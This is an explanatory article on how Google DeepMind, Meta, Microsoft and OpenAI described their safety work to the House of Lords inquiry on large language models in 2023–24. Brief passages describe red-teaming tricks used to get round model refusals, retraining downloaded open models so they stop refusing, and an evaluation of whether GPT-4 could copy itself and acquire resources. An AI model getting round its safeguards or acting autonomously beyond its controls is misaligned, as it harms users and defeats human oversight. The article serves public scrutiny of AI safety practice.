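# Frontier AI developers' evidence to the House of Lords inquiry on large language models, 2023–2024

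## The inquiry and the company promises it examined

In 2023 the Communications and Digital Committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the UK Parliament, held an inquiry into large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn patterns from large amounts of text and use them to generate more. ChatGPT runs on one. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI described their safety work to the committee, in writing, in person or both. Much of that work rested on voluntary commitments, public safety promises that no law requires and no regulator enforces. In its February 2024 report, *Large language models and generative AI*, the committee called it naïve to rely on such promises. It also saw a growing risk of regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve some of the regulated firms instead of the public.

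### What a Lords committee can and cannot do

A select committee is a group of members that one House of Parliament appoints to look into a subject and report back. The Communications and Digital Committee covers the media, digital matters and the creative industries. It had thirteen members during this inquiry. Baroness Stowell of Beeston, a Conservative, chaired it, and Michael Wooldridge, a professor of computer science at Oxford, was its specialist adviser.

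Such a committee can call witnesses, question them in public, publish their answers and recommend action, but it cannot pass laws, fine companies or give ministers orders. By convention the government answers each report in writing, though it may reject every recommendation. The House need not endorse the report either. When peers debated this one on 21 November 2024, Stowell moved only that the House "takes note" of it, according to Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024). That wording lets the House discuss a report without voting on its proposals.

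Written evidence is a document that a person or organisation submits and the committee publishes, in this inquiry with a number such as LLM0113. Oral evidence is what witnesses say at a hearing, which the committee publishes as a transcript with numbered questions (Q73, Q74 and so on). Parliamentary privilege covers both, so nobody can sue witnesses over what they tell a committee, but Parliament can treat a deliberate falsehood as contempt. A company therefore has reason to choose its words carefully, but nobody checks them as an auditor would. The three officials who staffed this inquiry (a clerk, a policy analyst and an operations officer) were not responsible for inspecting a company's models or rerunning its tests. A submission shows what a company was prepared to tell Parliament on a particular date, and readers need other sources to establish whether the company did what it described.

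### From the call for evidence to the report

The committee opened the inquiry on 7 July 2023 with a list of questions, reproduced in the Society for Computers and Law's *Communications and Digital Committee launches inquiry into large language models* (2023). The peers asked how the models would develop over three years, whether government policy dealt with them adequately, whether regulators had the skills and money to cope, and how the UK compared with the EU, the US and China. The list included no request for developers to describe or prove their own safety practices, because the inquiry set out to judge the government and the regulators. The companies described their testing as part of broader answers about risk and regulation, and they decided how much to include in their written submissions.

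Stowell showed an interest in the companies' influence from the start. In Computer Weekly's *Lords begin inquiry into large language models*, she said it was necessary to be clear about "who wields power" as the models spread, and warned against letting the scariest predictions distract from more pressing problems.

UK Parliament's inquiry page, *Large language models*, gives 5 September as the deadline for written evidence, but the committee kept accepting papers into the winter. The committee held thirteen numbered hearings between 12 September and 28 November, sometimes two in one afternoon, and heard 41 expert witnesses. The written evidence ran to more than 900 pages. On 12 December members visited Google, where staff demonstrated language-model tools and talked about AI in healthcare. UK Parliament's list of the inquiry's publications gives 2 February 2024 as the date of the report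 and 2 May as the date of the government's response.

The government hosted an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, partway through the inquiry. Microsoft and Meta appeared before the committee on 14 November and Google DeepMind on 21 November, all within three weeks of the summit. Their written submissions probably predate it. The committee's list of witnesses gives no submission dates, but the papers from Microsoft, Meta and Google all have lower numbers than the Bank of England's letter of 5 October, which is numbered LLM0099.

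### Which developers took part

Much of the argument concerned frontier models, which are general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable models of their time. Some developers publish a model's trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. The committee called these open models "open access" because people disagree about what "open source" means here. A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or the developer's partners, and others use it through an app or a programming interface.

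Companies are not always entirely open or entirely closed. Stowell put the choice to Google DeepMind and the German firm Aleph Alpha at the session of 21 November (House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Both witnesses called the answer complex. Zoubin Ghahramani of Google DeepMind said that his company had built many open models, "but not all", and that there were good reasons to be cautious about which ones to open.

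| Developer | Written evidence | Hearing | Witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | LLM0095 (with Google) | 21 November 2023, QQ 95–111 | Zoubin Ghahramani, vice-president of research |
| Meta | LLM0093 | 14 November 2023, QQ 73–82 | Rob Sherman, vice-president and deputy chief privacy officer for policy |
| Microsoft | LLM0087 | 14 November 2023, QQ 73–82 | Owen Larter, director of public policy, Office for Responsible AI |
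| OpenAI | LLM0113, dated 5 December 2023 | None | None |
| Stability AI | LLM0078 | 12 September 2023, QQ 1–11 | Ben Brooks, head of public policy |
| Hugging Face | LLM0019 | 8 November 2023, QQ 64–72 | Irene Solaiman, head of global policy |
| Mozilla.ai | None | 8 November 2023, QQ 64–72 | Moez Draief, managing director |
| IBM | None | 19 September 2023, QQ 12–20 | Peter Waggett, UK director of research |
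| Cohere | None | Probably 19 September 2023, QQ 21–28 | Phil Blunsom, chief scientist |
| Aleph Alpha | None | 21 November 2023, QQ 95–111 | Jonas Andrulis, founder and chief executive |

Hugging Face is mainly a platform where other people publish open models, and the committee heard it alongside Mozilla.ai in a session about open and closed development. OpenAI missed its scheduled hearing and sent written answers two weeks later. Meta and Microsoft sent policy executives, while Google DeepMind sent a research executive who was also a professor of information engineering at Cambridge, so the three witnesses brought different technical backgrounds to questions about testing.

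Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is the most conspicuous absence. The report by the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee names it with OpenAI and Google DeepMind as one of the few laboratories with the most advanced closed models, but Anthropic is not in Appendix 2, the full list of witnesses who gave written or oral evidence. Amazon and Inflection, another American developer, are missing too. Appendix 2 gives no reasons for absences, so it does not show whether these companies declined an invitation or never received one. Either way, the inquiry's record of what "the companies" said about safety covers only some of them.

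### The promises in force in 2023

On 21 July 2023, two weeks after the inquiry opened, the White House announced that seven companies had agreed to voluntary commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Four of the seven later gave evidence to the Lords. The law firm WilmerHale counted eight commitments in *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023). The White House grouped them under safety, security and trust in its fact sheet, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*.

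Under safety, the companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, and to share information about managing risks with each other, governments and researchers. Under security, they promised to protect unreleased model weights from theft and to help outsiders find and report vulnerabilities. Under trust, they promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated material, such as watermarks; to report publicly on each system's capabilities, limits, and suitable and unsuitable uses; to prioritize research on harms to society; and to apply AI to large social problems.

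The testing promise relied on red teaming, in which staff or outsiders deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm so that the developer can fix the faults. A capability evaluation instead tests whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help with a cyberattack. A developer might red-team a chatbot for months and learn a lot about how users get round its refusals without measuring how much a determined attacker would gain from the underlying model.

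The commitments had gaps from the start. They applied only to generative models more powerful than the industry frontier of the day, according to a legal summary in JD Supra, *Tech giants pledge responsible AI*, so they did not cover models already on sale in July 2023. The Associated Press reported on the day of the announcement that some of the promises called for outside oversight but did not specify who would do the auditing or hold the companies to account (PBS News, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, 2023). In practice, outside critics took on the job of holding the companies to account. They were still measuring Google against the White House text two years later, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).

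Four of the seven signatories (Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) also led the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the safe and responsible development of frontier systems. OpenAI's *Written evidence (LLM0113)* (2024) presented the Forum as a means of keeping the company's July promises, because the signatories had undertaken to work out best practices together. By December 2023 the Forum had hired an executive director, Chris Meserole, and announced a $10 million fund for independent safety research. Meta was not among the Forum's leaders and, with IBM, backed the AI Alliance, a rival group that campaigned for open science. Both bodies were made up of interested parties and had no public authority over their members.

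The Bletchley summit produced further promises. The UK government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before the meeting, and Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon did so. OpenAI told the committee that it had prepared for the summit by publishing "an update on our voluntary commitments", including its progress on frontier safety. Its Bletchley document was therefore largely a progress report on what it had promised in Washington. Publication made the promises easier for British officials to examine but gave no one the power to enforce them.

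Policies of this type were early versions of what people in the field now call a safety framework, a company's published policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. OpenAI did not yet have one when it wrote to the committee, but said that a new team would develop one.

### The UK's own arrangements

British law did little to back these promises up. In March 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry responsible for AI policy, published a White Paper, a formal statement of government policy. It proposed five principles: safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. Existing regulators were to take account of them in their own sectors, coordinated by a central government team. The principles had no statutory force,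 although ministers expected to legislate later to require regulators to consider them. Business groups liked the flexibility, but critics, including the National Union of Journalists, thought the plan would overburden regulators or put off hard decisions. The committee found that at the end of November 2023 regulators still did not know the central team's status or how it would work. The White Paper also did not create a licensing regime, under which a firm would need official permission to build, run or release certain kinds of model. UK law placed no general duty on frontier developers to test models for dangerous capabilities before release, or to show the government the results of any tests they ran.

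The government built a body that could run its own tests. In April 2023 it announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce to develop British capability and encourage the use of safe models, and in June it chose the technology investor Ian Hogarth to lead it. Hogarth told the committee at its first hearing that the Taskforce had recruited ten people with frontier expertise in eleven weeks, although private employers offered ten times the pay. By then ministers had renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce to stress its work on risk, and at Bletchley they announced that it would become the AI Safety Institute (AISI), with about £400 million to spend by the end of the decade. The work on adoption and national capability stayed in DSIT. The committee thought that attention had moved too far towards high-stakes safety, which includes catastrophic risk. It used "catastrophic" for harm on the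 scale of more than 1,000 UK deaths and tens of billions of pounds in financial damage. The government renamed the body again in 2025, as the AI Security Institute. At its founding AISI had money and a growing technical staff but no legal power to demand a model from a developer, so it needed the companies' consent to test models before release.

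## What the companies put in writing about safety

Like AISI, the peers depended on what developers chose to share. OpenAI had arranged to describe its safety work in person but instead did so in a five-page document.

### OpenAI's missed hearing

On 17 November 2023, Parliament announced that Sandro Gianella, OpenAI's head of European policy and partnerships, would give evidence on 21 November alongside Google DeepMind and Aleph Alpha. According to the House of Lords' *Lords Committee to quiz OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Aleph Alpha* (2023), peers planned to ask them about future capabilities, catastrophic security risk and its early warning signs, hallucinations (false answers that sound plausible), regulation and copyright.

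The same day, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. By Tuesday OpenAI was on its second interim replacement and most of its employees had threatened to leave. The hearing programme in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *21 November 2023* (2023) lists only Google DeepMind and Aleph Alpha for the session with AI laboratories. Stowell opened that session by telling viewers that nobody from OpenAI was available, for reasons she thought "apparent to all of us". She added, "I expect OpenAI to honour its commitment to this committee". OpenAI sent its answers on 5 December, exactly three months after the official deadline for written evidence.

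The upheaval came up once more that afternoon, when Baroness Fraser of Craigmaddie asked Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha whether governance might be a risk for some developers. Andrulis drew a comparison with the early internet and complained about the cost of complying with EU rules. The company whose governance was in the news had no representative at the session. In its written answers two weeks later, it did not describe the crisis or say who would now decide whether a model was safe to release. The committee had not asked about either in its written questions.

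The peers also lost the chance to follow up when evidence came by letter instead of at a hearing. When Fraser asked Andrulis what warning signs people should look for, he first gave a general answer about how broad the word "risk" is. She said, "Can I push you?", and asked whether credible warning indicators existed for the next generation of models. Andrulis then conceded, according to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's transcript, that the question was difficult, that models had surprised some of the best researchers in the field, and that "we are not 100% sure that we have everything under control". OpenAI received almost the same question in writing, so it could give a general answer without being pressed further.

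OpenAI's document is arranged under four questions, on future models, catastrophic risk, regulation and copyright. The peers had planned to cover these topics at the hearing, along with technical remedies for hallucination and bias, and Lord Kamall questioned the other two witnesses closely about hallucination. The written exchange contains no question about hallucination or bias, and OpenAI did not raise either problem itself.

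### The safety work OpenAI described

OpenAI wrote that before releasing any new system it carries out "rigorous testing", asks external experts for feedback, works on the model's behaviour with techniques such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, and builds safety and monitoring systems. That sentence makes up most of the company's account of its releases. OpenAI did not describe any specific test, say how long testing took or report any results.

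It was just as brief about the external experts, giving no names or numbers and not explaining what access they had. Access greatly affects what an expert can find. An expert who has a few days with a finished chatbot will mostly learn how it responds to awkward requests, while one who has months with an earlier version, before the developer has trained it to refuse, can learn what the underlying model is able to do.

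OpenAI had already published more on this elsewhere. The GPT-4 system card, a technical account released with the model in March 2023, describes the company's work with more than 50 outside experts. It also describes how the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, tested whether early versions of GPT-4 could copy themselves and acquire resources without human help, and found that they could not. A paragraph on that work would have given the peers a concrete example of a capability evaluation, including who did it and what they found.

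The one technique that OpenAI named, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a way of training a model to give answers that people prefer. A developer typically starts by training the model to imitate good answers that people have written to sample requests. Raters then rank several of the model's answers to the same request. The developer uses those rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives higher scores to the kind of answer that raters liked. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

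Training on raters' scores teaches a chatbot to follow instructions and to refuse requests such as one for a bomb recipe. The method changes which answers a model tends to give, but it does not measure how dangerous a model is or reliably erase what the model learned from its original training text. A user who finds a wording that the raters never considered may still get the recipe. The scores also depend on the raters' judgement, so on a specialised subject a confident wrong answer can score higher than a hesitant right one.

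OpenAI's fourth precaution, monitoring, deals with users who get past the model's training. The company said it continued to invest in systems to "detect and address misuse". Its main models are closed, so software or staff can look for suspicious patterns in requests and close accounts. OpenAI also told the committee that thousands of organisations were building products on its programming interface, so it had a lot of traffic to watch. It did not say how many cases of misuse it had found, how quickly it found them, or what it did next.

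OpenAI said that it was using GPT-4 to cut the time for "some safety processes" from months to hours. The claim links to an OpenAI blog post about content moderation, which means deciding whether text breaks a platform's rules. In the method described there, specialists write a rule, GPT-4 applies it to a set of examples, and the specialists compare its labels with their own. Where the labels differ, they look at GPT-4's reasons and rewrite the rule. A cycle that once took months of training human moderators can then take hours, which is a real benefit to moderation teams. The blog post does not support the claim that GPT-4 sped up the testing of new models for dangerous capabilities, though a peer who didn't follow the link could easily read OpenAI's sentence that way.

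OpenAI also pointed to its plans and to the White House commitments of July 2023, which it summarised. The safety passages in its evidence link to six web pages, all OpenAI's own, some of which are much more detailed than the evidence itself. OpenAI cited no outside evaluation of its models.

The plans centred on a new team called Preparedness, which would write OpenAI's first safety framework. This Preparedness Framework would set out how the company planned to evaluate the capabilities of frontier models, monitor them, and organise decisions during development. OpenAI described this work in the future tense while it was already selling access to GPT-4 and working on more capable models. It published a first version of the framework thirteen days later, on 18 December.

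### OpenAI's answer on catastrophic risk

In its second question to OpenAI, the committee asked how credible the likelihood was of catastrophic risk "which involves threat to life or financial instability", and whether there were credible warning indicators for the next generation of models. A warning indicator is a measurable sign that a model is nearing a dangerous ability, seen early enough for someone to act.

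On the first part, OpenAI gave no likelihood, either as a number or in words such as "unlikely". It said that it took the full range of risks seriously, from present systems to "the furthest reaches of superintelligence". It added that the scale and severity of the risks grow as models become more capable, particularly if a malicious person directs the model or if the model is "not properly aligned with human values". OpenAI did not say whether it thought harm was more likely to come from a malicious user or from a model doing something nobody wanted. It did not name a particular danger, such as a biological weapon or a cyberattack, or mention financial instability.

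In its evidence, OpenAI expected capability and safety to keep improving "in tandem", but it did not say how it measured safety or what would count as falling behind. The forecast is also hard to reconcile with the warning that risks grow as capabilities do. They can both be true if safety work keeps pace with the risks, but then the important question is how anyone would notice if it did not, which is more or less what the committee had asked.

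In its reply on warning indicators, OpenAI described tools for finding them but named no indicator. It said it was "exploring and building" evaluations for dangerous capabilities, ranging from simple automated tests to intensive work by human experts. It called measurement of the risks from frontier systems "still nascent" and said it was working with academic and industry specialists to improve it. It also welcomed the new AI Safety Institute as a body that could help fill a "crucial gap".

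OpenAI told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that the science needed to detect the gravest risks from its products was in its infancy. A week earlier, Professor Dame Angela McLean, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, had confirmed to the committee that there were no agreed warning indicators for catastrophic risk. She contrasted this with pandemics, for which the signs are well understood. The committee placed OpenAI's remark directly after hers in its report.

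The committee wrote that most of its evidence suggested catastrophic risks were "less likely within the next three years", though nobody should rule them out. Its footnote to that sentence cites OpenAI, misnumbered as LLM0013, along with Microsoft, Google and Google DeepMind, the Royal Academy of Engineering, DSIT and two oral answers. OpenAI's evidence contains no such estimate, and its only mention of three years is in the committee's own question about how models would develop. Perhaps the committee meant to cite OpenAI for the second half of the sentence, which says that the outlook could change as the abilities of the next generation of models became clearer. Either way, the footnote does not show that OpenAI thought a catastrophe unlikely before 2027, and it is weak evidence that Google or Microsoft did.

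The committee's report also describes three of the most plausible routes to a catastrophe, which indicate what a fuller answer from OpenAI might have covered. A model might make it easier to create and release a chemical or biological agent. Future models might carry out sophisticated cyberattacks with some independence, improving their own methods as they went. Or operators might connect a model to the systems behind water, gas or electricity supply, where a sudden failure could be very hard to repair because nobody can trace how the model reached its output. Each route suggests something to measure. For the first, an evaluator could give planning tasks to laboratory novices, half using the model and half using only a search engine, and compare how far each group gets.

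A company could then turn that measurement into a capability threshold, a result at which it promises to act. For example, it might promise that if novices using a model did twice as well as those without it, it would not release the model until safeguards had reduced the difference. OpenAI's evidence contains no such threshold for any danger. It also gives no conditions for delaying a release, withdrawing a model or stopping its training, and no indication of who inside OpenAI could order these steps.

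Anthropic had published a policy in September 2023 that defined levels of dangerous capability and committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind. OpenAI could have told the peers whether it intended to do the same, although the committee had not asked for thresholds and OpenAI's new team was about to write them. In its answer on regulation, OpenAI said that independent assessments should inform its decisions "at least in part", which lets the company decide how much weight to give outside advice.

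### Google, Meta and Microsoft

Google and Google DeepMind (in a joint paper, LLM0095), Meta (LLM0093) and Microsoft (LLM0087) answered the inquiry's general call for evidence, whereas OpenAI answered questions written for a frontier laboratory. The committee attributed fairly little on safety to the three papers. In its discussion of risk, release and liability, it quoted one sentence from Google and one from Microsoft. It otherwise paraphrased, and its footnotes often list several witnesses for a single claim.

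The record is thinnest on testing. The committee credited Google and Microsoft with calling for further action on testing regimes, but its passages on risk and high-risk models did not attribute to any of the three companies an account of how it tested its own models. The companies' papers may still contain such accounts, since the committee was writing recommendations for ministers and had little reason to reproduce descriptions of internal procedures. As a result, the committee's report presents large developers as advocates of testing but hardly ever describes tests they ran or what they found.

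The committee recorded that language models still hallucinated, showed bias, repeated private data from their training text and struggled with tasks that take several steps, and that people had trouble working out how the models arrived at an answer. Its footnote cites six organisations together, including Google and Microsoft, so it doesn't show which company admitted to which fault. The committee concluded that it was unclear how quickly anyone should use the models in high-stakes settings such as critical national infrastructure. It cited Google again, with academic witnesses, for the expectation that research on these faults was very likely to produce some improvement within three years. The two passages suggest that Google told Parliament in 2023 that its products had basic weaknesses and that it expected to reduce them. The committee did not say by how much, or whether Google would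 hold back a product in the meantime.

According to the committee, Google and Microsoft were generally very supportive of open technologies, but believed that powerful language models which anyone could download posed such serious security risks that they needed more guardrails. Google DeepMind's reason was that people can get round "any safeguards" on a model after its open release, and that the spread of its capabilities is "irreversible".

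The argument makes sense because several of the precautions OpenAI listed work only while the developer controls the model. Someone who downloads the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing requests, run it without input or output filters, and use it where the developer cannot monitor it. If the developer later discovers a serious problem, it can correct its own copy but cannot recall the others. The committee added that no central registry existed for tracing a released model's origin, and that research into marking models so that people could track them was at an early stage.

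Removing safeguards was also getting cheaper. The committee noted that developers could already train some open models in six hours for a few hundred dollars of rented computing. It also cited the leak of LLaMA, a model made by Meta, another company in the inquiry. After the model appeared on 4chan, a controversial online forum, users reportedly took less than two weeks to turn it into chatbots that produced hate speech, and they evaded takedown notices. This supports Google's claim about what happens once weights are in circulation, but it is weaker support for keeping models closed, because Meta had meant to limit LLaMA to approved researchers and lost control of it anyway. The committee similarly noted that hackers, spies or unhappy employees might release closed models.

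Google's claim that spread is irreversible is hard to dispute. Its claim about "any safeguards" is broader than these examples. It fits trained refusals and filters well, but fits less well where a developer has removed dangerous material from the training data. A user would then have to find that material and teach it to the model, which takes more skill than switching off a refusal. The argument also does not establish which models are too dangerous to publish. A developer would need reliable tests of dangerous capability to decide that, and OpenAI had just described the science behind those tests as nascent.

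Google and Microsoft also had money at stake, since Google sold access to closed models and Microsoft was OpenAI's main backer. The committee observed that stakeholders' "particular interests" partly shaped the arguments about openness. Google's claim could still be true, but peers had good reason to want to hear it from a source without a commercial interest. The Royal Academy of Engineering made part of the same claim when it warned that the overseas hosting of many models would make oversight difficult.

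Meta had the opposite interest, as the largest company among those publishing weights. Yet the committee's chapter on risk used Meta's paper for only one point, an observation that the market was moving towards faster development, release and customisation of increasingly capable open models. The footnote also cited Hugging Face and the Advertising Association. Google had described the same spread of capability as a danger, and the committee did not report that Meta's paper answered this objection. The committee cited the oral evidence of Meta's witness, Rob Sherman, for the company's views on responsibility and the benefits of the technology.

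Microsoft wrote that once other firms build on a model, its developers would "not be in a position to mitigate the risks" of many later uses, because they would have "little visibility" of them. If a bank builds a tool for assessing loan applications on a general-purpose model, for example, the developer does not know which customers the bank serves, what data it adds or whether staff check the results. The bank does know, so it is better placed to notice if the tool is unfairly turning down one group of applicants.

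Microsoft's point is reasonable as far as it goes, but firms that buy the models also had a complaint. Dr Zoë Webster, director of data and AI solutions at BT, told the committee that BT worried about being held accountable for a model when it had "no idea what data it was trained on, how it was tested" or what its limits were. The committee accepted that developers have the most insight into the base model and the most control over it. Developers usually also set the rules on acceptable use, and those that host their own models can see some of what their customers do, as OpenAI's monitoring for misuse shows. Microsoft's point therefore holds best for open models running on someone else's machines. With closed models, the developer and the customer each have information the other lacks, and a detailed published account of testing is one of the few ways for the customer to learn what the developer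 knows.

### Which of these claims an outsider could check

Some statements in these papers are much easier for outsiders to check than others. Readers could easily check OpenAI's promise of a Preparedness Framework by seeing whether the company published one and comparing the text with the description given to Parliament. They could also easily check whether the Preparedness team existed.

OpenAI said that it tested "any new system" before release. A single exception would break that rule, but what counts as an exception depends on what OpenAI meant by "new". In the same document, the company mentioned that it had recently launched GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT customised for particular purposes, and had added voice and image features to ChatGPT. It said that the GPTs used "today's model", so it might regard them as existing systems that need no further testing. A critic might reply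 that a chatbot with new instructions and tools can do harm that the original could not. The evidence does not show which meaning OpenAI intended, so an outsider could not say with confidence that the company had broken its rule.

"Rigorous" is harder still to judge. An independent specialist would need to know what the tests covered, how hard the testers tried to draw out dangerous behaviour, what they found, and whether OpenAI changed or delayed anything as a result. A company could run many easy tests and truthfully report that its model had passed them all. The sentence given to Parliament would also be accurate if the company had run excellent tests, learned something alarming and released the model anyway.

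Any competent researcher can test Google's warning about open models without Google's help, by downloading an open model, retraining it on a few hundred examples and checking whether it still refuses dangerous requests. Researchers would need OpenAI's own records to check its statement that it tests its models rigorously.

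## What Microsoft, Meta and Google DeepMind said about safety under questioning

The peers never got to question OpenAI in person about its tests. They questioned Owen Larter of Microsoft and Rob Sherman of Meta on 14 November 2023, and Zoubin Ghahramani of Google DeepMind and Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha a week later. The Communications and Digital Committee's notice of the first hearing, *Committee hears from Meta and Microsoft on large language models* (2023), listed four possible topics: the next generation of models, the differences between open and closed models, new regulation for frontier AI, and copyright. Safety testing was not listed. Much of what the witnesses said about their own safeguards came in answers to questions on other subjects.

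### Safeguards at Meta and Microsoft

Lord Kamall asked what companies could do about hallucination, or whether they would just offer "lots of disclaimers". According to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's transcript, Sherman replied with three steps that he thought anyone deploying a language model should take. They should choose training data carefully, for example by removing private information; train the model further, including with reinforcement learning, which he described as telling the model how to behave; and filter its output. He said a company that runs a social network, as Meta does, should also find and remove harmful posts, whether or not AI made them.

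These steps deal with harmful answers better than with false ones. A filter for hate speech or bomb recipes will let through a wrong answer about a medicine's dose. Reinforcement learning may help if raters reward the model for answering "I don't know" when it lacks the information, but Sherman did not say that Meta did this.

Kamall had asked whether companies would offer anything beyond disclaimers. Larter expected hallucinations to become less common, as they had over the previous year, and then pointed to Microsoft's transparency notes, which describe what a system can do, where it falls short, which uses it does not suit and what affects its performance. A hospital or bank choosing a product could learn a lot from such a note, but it is still a detailed disclaimer.

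Larter also said that safeguards should increase with the stakes. A music recommendation needs little protection, but a system that helps decide who gets a loan or a university place needs thorough testing for that use. This principle is sensible for finished products but harder to apply to a general-purpose model, because the same model can be used for both and its developer may not know about the second use. Larter partly addressed this by treating the next generation of frontier models separately. He said their developers should test them for risks before launch, since someone might use one to mount a cyberattack or make a bioweapon.

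Sherman's most specific claim about testing was that Meta had worked internally with experts to red-team Llama 2, the open model it had released that summer, for risks including privacy, safety and bioweapons. He said that people whom Meta had not engaged were also testing it. Meta had given the government more detail in October, in its safety document for the Bletchley summit (Meta, 2023). There, Meta described its red teamers as employees, contract workers and outside vendors, and gave examples of ways to trick a model, such as false premises, misspellings, metaphors, role play and requests in languages other than English.

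Sherman did not tell the peers what the bioweapons tests involved or what their results were, and nobody asked. Volunteers who have no arrangement with Meta usually get a model only when it is released to the public, so their findings can improve the next version but come too late to affect the decision to release the one they tested.

Meta had sometimes decided against publication. Near the end of the hearing, Baroness Stowell asked whether the two companies had shifted towards a mixture of open and closed models. Sherman said they had not, but mentioned a voice-generation system that Meta's research laboratory had built and chosen not to release openly. This was his best evidence that Meta's internal judgement could stop an open release. He did not name the system, and the only reason he gave was that Meta "did not think that was the right decision". The peers did not learn what danger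 Meta had seen in it, or whether Meta would also have decided against openly releasing a language model with a comparable danger.

Larter gave no comparable example of a Microsoft model that the company had tested or held back. He mentioned Bing Chat, which ran on OpenAI's technology, but did not mention OpenAI. The peers therefore did not find out whether Microsoft repeated OpenAI's tests, ran its own as well or relied on OpenAI's assurances.

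Microsoft's witness said that developers had made quick progress on the technology since 2017 but had more to do on safety, and he asked how anyone could design tests good enough to find the risks of the most powerful models. Just before this, he had said that the next year or so would bring a "further maturation of AI safety". The committee's report, published the following February (House of Lords, 2024), quoted that hopeful remark in its passage on existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently take control from it. The report left out his question and did not mention that he had described evaluation as unfinished work.

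Baroness Harding asked whether existing frontier models were already making misinformation worse. Sherman objected that nobody could agree on what a frontier model was, but accepted that generative AI brought new risks and gave people who spread misinformation more ways to produce it at scale. He said Meta put a visible watermark on images from its own generator and had developed Stable Signature, a research method for hiding a watermark inside an image so that investigators can later trace it to an AI tool. Larter described a similar standard for documenting where a picture or recording came from and how people have altered it. Sherman conceded that such measures do not solve the problem, because people who spread misinformation often present genuine material in a misleading context.

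### Could a developer recall an unsafe model?

Stowell then asked whether a developer that discovers a released model is unsafe could stop further use or recall the model "like any product recall". She thought one of the witnesses had mentioned recall in passing. According to the transcript, neither had, but the Bishop of Leeds had just quoted Ian Hogarth's remark that a closed system gives a government something closer to an off switch.

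Sherman said the answer depended on the technology and how people were using it. He called checks before release the "primary forcing function", meaning the main pressure on a company to get things right. After release, he said, much of the work is done by deployers, the businesses that put the model into products. Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* recommends that deployers take steps such as fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and filtering outputs. He also pointed to acceptable-use policies, the law and the terms of the model's licence.

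PC Gamer reported on this exchange the same day, calling Sherman's answer "somewhat rambling" and saying that Larter had not responded at all. This is a little unfair to Larter, because Stowell had said she was short of time and asked to move on unless there was something new and exciting to add, and he replied, "Please." But Sherman had not said whether Meta could recall a model. Meta could not recall copies of Llama 2 on other people's computers.

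A developer's ability to withdraw a model depends mostly on who holds the weights. If Microsoft finds that a model on its own servers gives dangerous instructions, it can switch the model off, go back to an earlier version or tighten the filters, and the change reaches all its users. It cannot take back text or code that the model has already produced. These changes may also break products that customers have built on the model, which gives the company a commercial reason to hesitate. If a partner hosts the model, the developer needs the partner's cooperation or a contract that compels it.

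A developer that gives the weights only to approved users has less control. It knows who received them and can ask for their deletion, perhaps under a contract, but it cannot easily check that every copy has gone. It also depends on every recipient to keep the files secure. Meta had already lost control of its first LLaMA model when the weights leaked beyond the researchers it had approved. Earlier in the hearing, Sherman had cited that model as a success, telling the Bishop of Leeds that "by open sourcing it" Meta had enabled the community to make it run on a laptop. He may have been thinking of the accompanying code, which Meta did publish, but the weights had spread because of the leak. No peer mentioned the leak then or when Stowell asked about recall.

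The developer of a freely downloadable model such as Llama 2 can remove its own copy, ask other websites to do the same, and publish a corrected version with a warning. Many businesses would presumably switch to the corrected version, but copies on private computers would keep working, even without an internet connection, and anyone who had one could post it again.

Stowell's comparison with other products helps to show why recalling an open model could protect people much better from a malfunction than from deliberate misuse. If a manufacturer recalls a kettle that might catch fire, its owners have every reason to stop using it. Similarly, a software firm whose model writes insecure code would probably welcome a warning. A fraudster whose model writes convincing scam letters would not, because that ability is the reason for keeping the model.

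Sherman's measures for the period after release have the same weakness. In the August 2023 edition of the guide for deployers, Meta (2023) calls the contents "recommendations" and expects them to change as research advances. A later edition, Meta's *Responsible Use Guide*, covers choosing a use for the model, writing a content policy, preparing data, and training and evaluating the model. New America's *Responsible Use*, a commentary on the guide, notes how much space Meta gives to ways for users to report problems, such as a button to press when the AI produces something troubling. This is good advice for a company that wants a safe product, but someone who wants a dangerous one will leave out safeguards such as filters and reporting buttons.

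Three weeks after the hearing, Meta added practical help for deployers by announcing Purple Llama, a project that included a tool for measuring how often a model suggests insecure code and making it harder to get malicious code out of it. Axios noted in its report on the launch, *Meta releases more security guidelines for AI models* (2023), that critics had found the guide insufficient.

A licence lets a company take legal action against a business that breaks its terms, if it can identify the business and a court has jurisdiction. Google also relied on licence terms when it later published the weights of its Gemma models. But bad actors are unlikely to care about breaking a licence, as The Decoder's *Google open source AI is a spectrum not a binary choice* observed in an account of Google's position. Google (2024) concluded in comments to a US government agency that developers would have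 to meet a "very high safety threshold" before releasing the weights of frontier models. It also listed "When is a model 'too risky' to release openly?" among the questions the field still needed to agree on.

Sherman's emphasis on checks before release therefore makes sense, because a company that cannot get a model back has to find the serious faults first. The obvious next question was which test result would have led Meta to withhold Llama 2. The committee would have learned more from an answer than from a general account of red teaming, but Stowell had run out of time for the subject.

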